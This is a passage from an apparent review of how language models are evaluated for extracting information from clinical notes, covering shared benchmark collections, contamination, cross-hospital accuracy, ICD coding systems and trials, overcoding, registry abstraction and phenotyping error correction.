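Few hospitals can publish their notes, so many teams test on the same public collections. The best known come from a series of competitions called i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and later n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), in which the organisers release annotated notes and every team works on the same test set. The 2010 i2b2 collection, in the version that Peng and colleagues used, has 871 discharge summaries and progress notes with 45,009 annotated problems, tests and treatments. The 2018 n2c2 collection covers drugs and their side effects in 505 discharge summaries, and the 2022 one covers topics such as employment, living situation and substance use in 1,877 notes.

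MIMIC is a larger source of raw notes, which teams annotate themselves. It is not fully independent of the 2010 i2b2 collection, because some of the i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC.

Because these notes circulate widely, a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. This is certain for some encoders. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) lists MIMIC-III among the training data of GatorTron and ClinicalBERT. Outsiders can only test proprietary models for signs of contamination. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis built on MIMIC records, cut radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked each model to continue. It compared each continuation with the real ending and, because radiologists reuse stock phrases, with a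 randomly chosen report. An open-weight model never reproduced ten consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) of the real ending, though a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The results for the proprietary models did not prove memorisation, but they did not rule out earlier exposure either.

It is unclear how much contamination raises extraction scores. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* examined the effect on medical exam questions. MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B had the highest contamination ratios, 0.25 and 0.12, and both were notably less accurate on 200 uncontaminated questions. The effect on annotated notes is probably smaller, because exam questions often circulate with their answers, whereas a model that has seen a note may not have seen its annotations. Mukherjee and colleagues, who drew about half their notes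 from MIMIC, reached the same conclusions about model size and age after adjusting for the source of the notes, but that adjustment does not show how the models would have scored on notes they had never seen.

Test notes can also come from patients who have other notes in the team's own training set, as 18 of 217 did in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*. Removing those 18 raised each of the nine models' average F1 by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, so the overlap had not inflated the results. However, so few notes could hardly have changed them much.

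### Encoder and generative models on the same notes

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned encoders and generative models on five collections of annotated notes and scored them by strict matching. On entity recognition, the best encoder, a large version of GatorTron, averaged 0.895, and the best generative model, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on clinical text, averaged 0.898. The gap was wider on relation extraction, with 0.866 for encoders and 0.898 for generative models. The encoders could not mark overlapping entities, such as "unemployed" inside "currently unemployed", and the generative models sometimes listed the same entity twice.

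*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares two encoders with nine open-weight generative models on case reports annotated with 113 categories. After fine-tuning, the eight generative models with at least 13 billion parameters all beat the encoders, provided the output limit was long enough for their answers. Without fine-tuning or examples, the best generative model scored only 0.337, and forcing the output into a fixed structure did not solve the problem.

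| Study | Task and measure | Fine-tuned encoders | Fine-tuned generative models | Prompted generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Entities in five English collections, strict F1 | 0.865–0.895 | 0.888–0.898 | 0.360 at best, no examples, four collections |
| *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* | 113 entity types, relaxed F1 | 0.836–0.841 | 0.882–0.914 | 0.337 at best, no examples |

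Fine-tuning matters more here than the type of model. A prompted model has to infer the annotators' conventions, such as whether to mark "severe" as part of the headache, and it can learn much about them from a few labelled samples. Peng and colleagues' best prompted model, already trained on three other collections, scored 0.360 on a new collection with no samples from it and 0.735 after fine-tuning on five. Without the training on other collections, it scored 0.016 with no samples.

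*Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports similar results with French notes at a Swiss hospital. Small open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters scored at most 0.34 when prompted to find details that identify patients, while a fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The low scores for prompting all come from open-weight models, most of them small, so they don't show how well the leading commercial models of late 2026 would do. On the narrower task of detecting negation, GPT-5.3 Chat scored nearly as high as Weng and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders.

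Average scores also hide differences between conditions. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT and Claude models had an estimated F1 of about 93% for hypertension and about 77% for drug abuse. The Llama family, which included some very small models, scored 77% and 12%. Only nine of the 380 notes documented drug abuse, so its scores are imprecise, but a hospital looking for one condition would still learn little from an average over 29 conditions.

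Encoders still need much less computation. On the i2b2 notes, Hu and colleagues' encoder took 1.6 seconds per note on one graphics processor, while their largest Llama model took 35.7 seconds on two. At those speeds, a million notes would take about 19 days with the encoder and more than a year with Llama. Peng and colleagues measured only a twofold difference between a small encoder and an 8-billion-parameter model, so the amount of computation depends heavily on model size and set-up. Hu and colleagues recommend encoders for hospitals with plenty of labelled notes and generative models for those with few.

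### How far accuracy falls at another hospital

The same study gives one of the clearer measurements of how accuracy changes between sites. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models mostly on notes from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas, with small additions from two other sources, then tested them on 50 i2b2 notes held out of training. Accuracy fell on the i2b2 notes, and because the same team had annotated all the notes, the fall should mainly reflect differences in the notes rather than in the annotation rules.

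| Model and task | UT Physicians, strict F1 | i2b2, strict F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, entities | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3 70B, entities | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.060 |
| Encoder, relations | 0.898 | 0.703 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 70B, relations | 0.937 | 0.744 | 0.193 |

When tested on new notes, the generative model, Llama, lost about half as much as the encoder on entity recognition. Under relaxed matching, the drops in score shrink to 0.061 for the encoder and 0.032 for Llama, so roughly half of each loss came from disagreements about where an entity begins or ends. The results for relations are more worrying, because both models lost about 19 points on the task that includes negation and time, and Llama no longer had an advantage on new notes.

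The test was probably too easy, for two reasons. The training data included 25 notes from MIMIC-III, which comes from one of the hospitals behind the i2b2 notes, so the test site was not entirely new. The 50 test notes also include no problems that belong to someone other than the patient, so the test can't show whether either model, given notes from another hospital, would still assign the breast cancer to Ruth Doyle's mother.

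Hasheminasab and colleagues tested how well models trained on US notes work on notes from Pakistan. Six clinical experts labelled 200 notes from a Pakistani network of cancer hospitals by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders on US notes from i2b2 and tested them on both US and Pakistani notes. They then fine-tuned the same encoders on Pakistani notes (120, according to the paper's dataset table). The F1 scores below are for problems, tests and treatments.

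| Encoder | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Trained and tested in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron (base) | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 |

The encoders lost 15 to 26 points on the Pakistani notes, and local training recovered most of that. The training took about an hour and a half on a single processor, which many hospitals could manage. However, the locally trained versions scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on the US notes. Different teams had labelled the two collections, so part of the loss may come from differences in labelling. The study found the same pattern with nine drug-related labels, but the published results for GatorTron and ClinicalBERT on the Pakistani notes in that test are identical to four decimal places, including the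 confidence intervals, so one set is probably a copying error.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) appeared to be the exception, scoring 0.910 on the Pakistani notes and 0.767 on the US ones without local training. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training may have helped it cope with unfamiliar notes. But its scores don't seem comparable with those of the encoders. In all four of its extraction tests, accuracy equals recall exactly, and F1 is not the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This happens when a program averages over all labels in proportion to their frequency. If that average included the many words that belong to no entity, it would have made the task look easier. Comparing ChatGPT's own two scores is more informative, and gives no sign that exposure to public notes helped it.

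Tests at a second site are still uncommon in some parts of the field. In one review of work on social drivers of health, only 21% of studies had used an external dataset (cited in Livieratos, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing*).

### Extraction from cancer records

Cancer researchers have a particular need for extraction, because the stage of a tumour or its response to treatment is often recorded only in a report. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) searched one database, MEDLINE, in June 2024 and included 24 of the 817 papers screened. Eighteen of these used BERT or a related model and six used ChatGPT, so the review largely describes an older generation of models. Sixteen studies fine-tuned a model. Ten of those were from 2022 to 2024 according to the results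 section and the review's table, although the abstract gives eight.

The accuracy figures are mostly high but hard to compare. In one study of lung cancer CT reports, GPT-4 extracted 98.6% of the data correctly and GPT-3.5 extracted 84%. In another, GPT-4 identified the tumour, lymph node and metastasis stages in pathology reports with 99%, 95% and 94% accuracy. An encoder for breast cancer records had an F1 of 0.866 under strict matching and 0.904 under relaxed matching. Another, for distinguishing two kinds of brain tumour, stayed below 0.78, and one general cancer encoder did no better than older methods. Nine of the 24 studies listed accuracy as a limitation. A few of the papers aren't about extraction as meant here, including one on interviews with patients and one on translating radiology reports into plain language.

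Eighteen studies used data from more than one institution. That doesn't by itself show that a model works at a new hospital, since a team can pool notes from several hospitals and then train and test on the same mixture. Chen, Alnassar and colleagues call for tests on outside groups of patients, comparisons with older methods, and agreed thresholds for acceptable accuracy. They also conclude that these tools can reduce administrative work and give clinicians more time with patients. Their table of results doesn't support that conclusion, because the main outcomes measure the models' output, not clinicians' time.

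### Goals-of-care notes

Some facts in clinical notes can't be captured in a short span of text. A goals-of-care note, for example, records a conversation about what treatment a seriously ill patient would want, and clinicians may need its contents urgently. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 such notes from one US academic centre. For each note, nurses recorded the patient's priorities, the code status (what life-sustaining treatment the patient wants), who should decide if the patient cannot, and any completed forms. The researchers then prompted Mistral 24.07, an open model, to fill in the same four fields. They gave it no examples and told it to write "Not stated" where the note gave no answer.

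The researchers compared numerical vectors of the model's and the nurses' answers instead of calculating F1, because the wording of a correct answer can vary. On a scale where 1 is the highest similarity, the average was 0.814 for code status, 0.781 for forms, 0.770 for priorities and 0.609 for the decision maker. These scores are not shares of correct answers, and such measures can miss a negation, so an answer that reversed the patient's wishes could still score well. As a more direct check, a hospital doctor rated answers for 20 notes without knowing who had written the answers. The model averaged 3 out of 5 and the nurses 4.

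Ekbote and colleagues propose a panel on the record's home page that would show the four facts and link to the source of each. Their test shows that a model can recover some of these facts from a note, but it doesn't show that the panel would help anyone. The study also used only one note per patient, so the model never had to identify the latest of several conversations. If a patient had changed her mind about resuscitation last month, the panel would have to show the new decision, and the doctor on duty would have to see it in time.

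## Tests against assigned codes: diagnosis and billing coding

Hospitals keep the codes for almost every past admission, so researchers can test a coding model on thousands of records without paying anyone to annotate them. But coders assigned those codes to report and bill for a stay, under time pressure, and they made mistakes.

### What the codes are for

ICD-10-CM, the US version of the ICD, has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. American doctors bill for procedures with a separate list, Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Scandinavian hospitals receive part of their funding based on the ICD codes they report, and health authorities use the same codes to measure the volume and quality of care, as Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. US insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay based on its diagnosis-related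 group (DRG). There are more than 700 of these groups, with strict rules for choosing among them, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). The order of the codes matters because the main diagnosis largely decides the group, and secondary diagnoses can move the stay into a better-paid tier.

A coder works from the discharge record. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* that coding takes an average of 22 minutes per inpatient in Taiwan. Coders at their hospital start with the discharge diagnosis, then consult the history, operation note, pathology report and treatment course. Under the US rules, a coder looks up each condition in an Alphabetical Index, checks the code's full entry in the Tabular List, applies that chapter's rules and leaves out conditions that did not affect care during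 the stay.

Rare codes are difficult for models because there are few examples to learn from. Over one year at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, half of the 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes in use appeared nine times or fewer, while the most common appeared 140,560 times. Injuries are also difficult because one injury can need several codes. A broken wrist may need one for the fracture, one for the fall and one for where it happened, and the note may include little about the location.

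### Three ways for a model to assign codes

The oldest of the three approaches treats coding as classification. An encoder processes the note, calculates a score for every code on a fixed list and returns the codes that score above a threshold. PLM-ICD, a widely used classifier, works this way and cannot return a code that is missing from its list.

In direct generation, a model writes the codes as text, either without further training or after fine-tuning on coded records. It can produce codes that do not exist. Fine-tuning doesn't help with codes missing from the training records. The models that Dai, Li and colleagues trained on records from 2019 to 2021 failed to produce Z86.16, the code for a past COVID-19 infection.

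Retrieving candidate codes and then checking them is closest to what a human coder does. In *Code Like Humans*, Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CodeSeeker, which covers all of ICD-10. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes the checking stage in more detail. For each candidate, the program adds related codes from the official hierarchy and index, and a model then accepts or rejects each code against the note.

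Suppose Ruth Doyle's discharge text reads:

> Lobar pneumonia, right lower lobe, no effusion. Treated with doxycycline as allergic to amoxicillin. Type 2 diabetes, glucose monitored, metformin continued.

The model first lists the phrases that might need a code. A search of the index then returns candidate codes, and the model checks each one against the text and the code's official entry.

| Phrase | Candidate | Decision |
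|---|---|---|
| Lobar pneumonia | J18.1, lobar pneumonia | Accept, and list first because it caused the admission |
| No effusion | J90, pleural effusion | Reject, because she has none |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9, without complications | Accept |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.65, with high blood glucose | Reject, because the text mentions no high reading |
| Allergic to amoxicillin | Z88.0, penicillin allergy | Accept |
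| Metformin continued | Z79.84, long-term use of oral diabetes drugs | Accept, because the entry for E11 asks for it |

A program might find the last code only after reading the entry for diabetes, so it can miss such a code if it finishes all its searches before it starts checking. An agent, a model that chooses its own next step, can go back to the index.

### From code descriptions to whole records

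In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues ran an early test of direct code generation. In December 2023, they gave each model the official description of every ICD-9-CM, ICD-10-CM and CPT code used at Mount Sinai in a year and asked for the matching code.

| Model | ICD-9-CM, exact match | ICD-10-CM, exact match | CPT, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
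| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

These rates give a code that appears once the same weight as one that appears 100,000 times. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes that favoured common ones, GPT-4 gave the right code or an equivalent one 78% of the time. More importantly, the study gave the models no patient notes. It tested whether they had memorised a list that any hospital computer can look up, although Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) described them to the public as poor medical coders.

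Giving a model a search tool largely solves that problem. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) had 33 models choose primary care codes from supplied search results. Twenty-eight reached an F1 above 0.8, and most almost never invented a code. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites near-perfect accuracy on single ICD-10-CM terms for models with lookup tools, but says these gains don't carry over evenly to other coding tasks.

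Whole discharge summaries are much harder to code. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston records. They chose 150 notes so that rare codes would count as much as common ones, and another 153 with at least one code for an injury or its cause. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, and the last three rows use Claude Opus 4.6.

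| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injury codes: rare | Injury codes: uncommon | Injury codes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (PLM-ICD) | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| Generation from memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |
| Fixed search and check (CodeSeeker) | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
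| Agent with nine lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

CodeSeeker scored more than twice as high as the classifier on rare codes but slightly lower on common ones, the same pattern Motzfeldt and colleagues had reported. CodeSeeker scored near zero on codes for injuries themselves as well as codes for their causes, so the problem may be a gap in this program's search rather than a weakness of every fixed workflow. The agent did better on these codes but still missed most of them, and between 66% and 86% of the ones it missed never appeared in its searches. Even with Opus 4.6, only 56% of the codes the agent submitted matched the hospital's.

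Dai, Li and colleagues report higher scores for BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter generative model that they fine-tuned on about 100,000 Taiwanese discharge summaries. On held-out summaries from the same hospital, it reached an F1 of 0.780, compared with 0.678 for PLM-ICD. However, that hospital's doctors write most of the codable diagnoses in one section, so the model was largely converting a list of diagnoses into codes. At a second hospital, where the relevant information is more scattered, its F1 fell to 0.620.

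### Trials with human coders

Most coding software is meant to suggest codes to a person, so a trial has to measure what coders do with the suggestions. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* reports an early test in which eight coders worked with and without a non-generative tool. With the tool, their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but they saved no time.

Chomutare and colleagues found the reverse in their crossover trial of Easy-ICD. The tool combines a BERT encoder with fuzzy logic and is not a generative model. It suggests five to seven codes, all from the chapter on digestive diseases. Fifteen Swedish and Norwegian coders each coded ten long and ten short Swedish discharge summaries on a website. The median time on long notes was 270 seconds without the tool and 121.5 seconds with it. On short notes it was 101.5 seconds without the tool and 119 with it, not a significant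 difference. Accuracy was higher with the tool on both long notes (67% against 62%) and short ones (70% against 60%), but neither gain was significant.

The trial's design makes the time saving less certain. In a crossover trial, each person normally does the same kind of task both ways, but here nobody coded long notes both with and without the tool. Six of the nine people who coded them without it were Norwegians reading Swedish, while five of the six who had the tool were Swedes. The mostly Swedish group was also faster on the short notes, which it coded without the tool, so part of the difference may be due to language. The website also assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random.

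Dai, Li and colleagues tested generative models in live coding. Ten certified coders rotated between manual work and three assistants for 13 weeks in late 2024, and the analysis covers 10,688 summaries. Two of the assistants, BioMistral and PubMedGPT-2, generate codes, and the third is an older kind of classifier. Coders worked significantly faster with each assistant than they did manually.

The paper concludes that accuracy was maintained, but it gives no accuracy figures for the finished codes with and without AI help. Time savings are poor evidence of accuracy. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, yet its F1 on the trial's records was 0.528, compared with at least 0.754 for BioMistral. The coders may have had fewer suggestions to check, or they may have checked less. The share of summaries coded with AI also rose from 37% in October to 91% in December. Manual coding was therefore concentrated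 in the first month, and any general speed-up over the autumn would have made the assistants appear to save more time. Dai, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not clean causal estimates.

### When the coder is wrong

All the F1 scores above measure agreement with codes assigned by the hospital or by one expert, and audits suggest that hospital codes are often wrong. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Swedish finding that 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong, and a Norwegian audit of selected records that found errors in up to 40% of main diagnoses for lung disease. For their own trial, a senior coder recoded the 20 notes, consulting a colleague on difficult cases. Without the tool, participants agreed with these codes on only 61% of notes, although 11 of the 15 had more than five years' experience. A model that disagrees with the reference codes this often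 may be no worse than a practising coder.

*Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models* tested the stored codes directly by using GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, to extract diagnoses from outpatient notes on patients aged up to 21 and comparing them with the codes recorded for the same visits. The extracted diagnoses exactly matched the codes only 18.7% of the time. If the stored codes had been the reference standard, the model would have appeared to perform very poorly. Clinical experts then reviewed 130 of the notes.

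| Compared with expert review | Precision, exact code | Recall, exact code | Precision, broader category | Recall, broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Stored codes | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The stored codes were nearly always right but left out most of the diagnoses the experts found in the notes. The model found more of those diagnoses than the stored codes included, but it also made more false entries. Some of the omissions were probably legitimate, since a coder needs to report only the conditions that mattered at that visit. But a test against stored codes would count many of the model's correct diagnoses as false positives.

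This problem also affects comparisons between models. A classifier trained on one hospital's codes learns what its coders usually omit, and scores well by omitting the same things. A general-purpose model that wasn't trained on those codes has no such advantage. Some of PLM-ICD's lead on common codes in Yock's test may therefore come from learning Boston coding habits. Yock and colleagues acknowledge that the MIMIC-IV labels include conditions that do not appear in the notes. Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by asking coders to review the disagreements without knowing which codes came from the model.

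### Overcoding

Overcoding means reporting a condition or degree of severity that the record does not support. Ruth Doyle had pneumonia, but an oxygen saturation of 94% without extra oxygen doesn't justify a code for acute respiratory failure. If software proposed that code anyway, it could move her stay into the best-paid tier. A more ordinary cause of overcoding is the medical history. Adding it to the input improved the scores of Dai, Li and colleagues' model, but a history mixes active conditions with old ones, and a model that codes both will overcode. If a model consistently added conditions, the errors would accumulate across a hospital's bills, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

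Neither trial measured whether the software led coders to submit more unsupported codes. The main evidence on this question comes from insurers, who have a financial interest in the answer. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans from April 2022 to March 2025. In hospitals where codes for anaemia after childbirth had grown most, the share of maternity stays with that code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria.

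The audit is good evidence of overcoding at that system, but the analysis doesn't identify which hospitals used AI, so the link to AI rests on timing. The hospitals where rates rose quickly also started well below the others, which were already at 7.9%, so some of the rise could be catching up. Flat transfusion rates don't prove that the diagnoses were false, because milder anaemia often needs only iron.

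*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports a newer Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimate of $942 million in extra costs over two years. Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation, and the American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, since the stored codes in the GPT-OSS study omitted a great deal. The Peterson Health Technology Institute adds in *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) that more intensive coding would raise health costs even if every code were accurate.

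Ambient scribes can have a similar effect, because a fuller note supports more codes. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe at the University of California San Francisco with 867 who did not. Adopters billed slightly more per visit and saw slightly more patients, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. The study did not establish whether the extra billing came from more care, more accurate coding or overcoding. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an oncology practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe, and note that such increases often reflect details that doctors used to omit.

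Coding rates can also be lower with an AI scribe. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, 9% of visits with a scribe had a code for depression, compared with 11% to 12% of visits without one. Nobody checked those visits for missed depression, so the difference could reflect undercoding or a different mix of patients.

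## Tests against manual chart review: research data and trial screening

Billing codes leave out much of what a chart contains, so researchers who need reliable facts about patients usually have someone read the charts. These readers enter data into registries, select patients for study cohorts and look for patients who could join a trial. An LLM can replace the reader or do a first pass that a person checks.

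### Filling a registry

A registry collects the same facts about every patient with a particular disease or treatment. US cancer registrars read pathology, radiology and operation reports along with clinic notes, then enter values such as the tumour's site and the date of diagnosis in a standard format. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* that each case takes several hours and that complete state data can take up to three years to reach researchers.

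Fuchs and colleagues tested five models on the records of 5,939 patients with seven kinds of cancer at a North Carolina health system. They gave each model the official definitions and coding instructions for eight variables, without worked examples, and compared its answers with the registrars' entries.

| Variables | Best models' agreement with the registry |
|---|---|
| Tumour grade, stage and side of the body | F1 about 0.8 |
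| Primary site, lymph nodes examined, lymph nodes positive | F1 about 0.77 |
| Dates of diagnosis and first treatment, exact | About 55% correct |
| The same dates, within 30 days | About 85% correct |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but GPT-OSS-120b was often close behind at about a forty-fifth of the cost. Fuchs and colleagues think dates were hard because they often appear in a report's header data rather than its text. An error of a few weeks matters little when a researcher is looking for possible trial participants, but dates in a registry must be exact to the day.

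The test was easier than the registrars' job in one important way, because the researchers kept the input short by giving the models only reports from 60 days before to 365 days after the diagnosis date in the registry. A program in live use would not have that date, because finding it is part of the task. The scores also cover only patients whose records fitted within every model's input limit, which probably excluded some of the longest charts.

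On the other hand, any mistake by a registrar counted against the models. Liu, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, put the accuracy of human abstraction at 72% to 95%, depending on the task. In radiation oncology, the model in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* matched 83.8% of the routinely entered values, taking 16 seconds a note, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of those routine values were wrong.

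Models score much higher on synthetic records. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model extracted 14 facts from each of 40 synthetic letters with 99.5% accuracy in 3.7 minutes, while a person took 133.8 minutes and reached 98%. A model is unlikely to match that accuracy or speed on the work of a registrar who has to reconcile dozens of reports on one patient.

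Liu and colleagues searched for studies of registry extraction up to June 2025 and found only 15. One tested generative models, using 25 German pathology reports. Eleven of the 15 had no external validation, although five reported that a registry had put the program to use.

### Checking the model's work

Most proposals keep a person in the process. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) describe rebuilding part of a research database at Mount Sinai in New York this way. Their program sends a patient's notes in batches to MedGemma, an open model. For each value it finds, the model returns a quotation and the number of the source note. Fixed rules then combine the answers, and a reviewer accepts or corrects each value with the supporting passage on screen.

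Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed ten patients by hand and ten with the program. The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the program. Accuracy rose from 68% (142 of 207 values) to 89% (185 of 207), with the largest gains on facts scattered across several notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a person reading under time pressure may stop at the first plausible answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports a time saving of over 90% in another clinical setting.

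These accuracy figures call for some caution because the reference standard came from one clinician and the team left out patients with the longest and shortest records. The team also excluded variables that appeared fewer than four times, so the study provides little evidence about rare findings. More seriously, the reviewer never sees values the model misses. MedGemma alone averaged 69.3% accuracy across twelve variables, including three that counted as zero because it returned nothing for them. It averaged about 92% on the other nine. A reviewer can correct a wrong entry quickly but has to go back to the chart to notice a missing one, which reduces the time saved.

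### Quality measures

Hospitals also pay people to read charts for quality reporting. SEP-1, the US government's measure of sepsis care, takes 63 steps to calculate. The University of California, San Diego, has to report only 20 cases a month, so its doctors usually learn of a failure three or four months after the patient goes home, if at all.

In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assess every eligible patient in two emergency departments at discharge. They ran the model three times and took the majority answer. Experienced reviewers then checked each case and agreed with that answer 92% of the time. The team randomly assigned 66 doctors to receive either quick feedback based on these assessments or the usual delayed feedback.

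Among the 301 patients analyzed, care complied with SEP-1 in 82.9% of cases in the prompt-feedback group and 70.1% in the control group. Most of the gain came from a single item, which requires a set volume of fluid or a documented reason for giving less. Doctors failed that item in 1.7% of cases with prompt feedback and 13.2% without. Boussina and colleagues accept that the doctors may have improved their documentation more than their treatment. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. The trial also tested the effect of prompt feedback, not the model's reading of the charts. Doctors might have improved just as much if a person had reviewed every chart that quickly, but the model made such a review affordable.

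### Defining a patient group

Before researchers can study a disease, they have to decide which patients have it. Doing this with a program is called computable phenotyping. According to *SHREC*, the team usually chooses the relevant data, prepares them and applies a rule or model that sorts patients into groups. Hospitals also use the same definitions for trial recruitment, decision support and quality reports.

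A model can read single notes well and still classify patients poorly. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* used GPT-4 and hand-written rules to classify 584 patients with Crohn's disease. For disease behavior, F1 was at least 0.90 on single notes but at least 0.66 on whole patients. For age at diagnosis, the minimum fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The patients had about 85 notes each, which gives a program many chances to misclassify a patient because of one wrong or outdated statement.

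Newer models may read notes better. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) found that GPT-5.2 came close to human agreement on 17 kinds of neurological finding in 100 notes from one centre. But the model assessed each note separately, so the study doesn't show how well it can combine several notes to reach a conclusion about a patient.

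### How a good score can produce a bad dataset

Suppose a team wants to study rheumatoid arthritis and has records for 10,000 patients, 500 of whom (5%) have the disease. The model correctly identifies 90% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly excludes 95% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Has arthritis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects | 450 | 475 | 925 |
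| Model leaves out | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Ruth Doyle would be among the 450 patients the model correctly selects. The 475 it wrongly selects might include a patient whose note reads "sats 94% on RA", where "RA" means room air, not rheumatoid arthritis. The model's accuracy is 94.75%, but only 48.6% of the patients it selects have the disease, and the apparent prevalence is 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%.

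A validation study could easily miss this problem. If the team tested the model on 500 patients with arthritis and 500 without, it would select 450 of the first group and 25 of the second, for a precision of 94.7%. Precision depends on how common the disease is, so a figure from a balanced test set does not apply to a hospital's whole population.

*Identifying Pediatric Long COVID* shows a similar result with real patients and an algorithm that was not an LLM. Clinicians who reviewed the charts confirmed long COVID in only 156 of the 318 children the algorithm had selected (49%). The condition was common in that sample, so the low confirmation rate was mainly due to the algorithm's specificity of 61%.

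Misclassification also distorts comparisons. If 20% of patients with arthritis return to hospital within a month, compared with 10% of patients without it, the true risk ratio is 2. But the selected group includes patients with and without arthritis, and about 14.9% of them return, compared with about 10.1% of those left out. The study would report a risk ratio of about 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to readmission. They may not be, because patients who often come to hospital have longer records, which give a model more chances to find a false match. If 30% of the false positives returned to hospital, the study would report a ratio of about 2.8. So researchers can't assume that extraction errors only make an effect look smaller.

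### Correcting the errors

If a team knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the prevalence with a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the correct prevalence. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. A team that estimated a specificity of 95% from only 200 patients without arthritis could not rule out a true value of 91% or 97%, which would give a corrected prevalence below 1% or above 7%, respectively.

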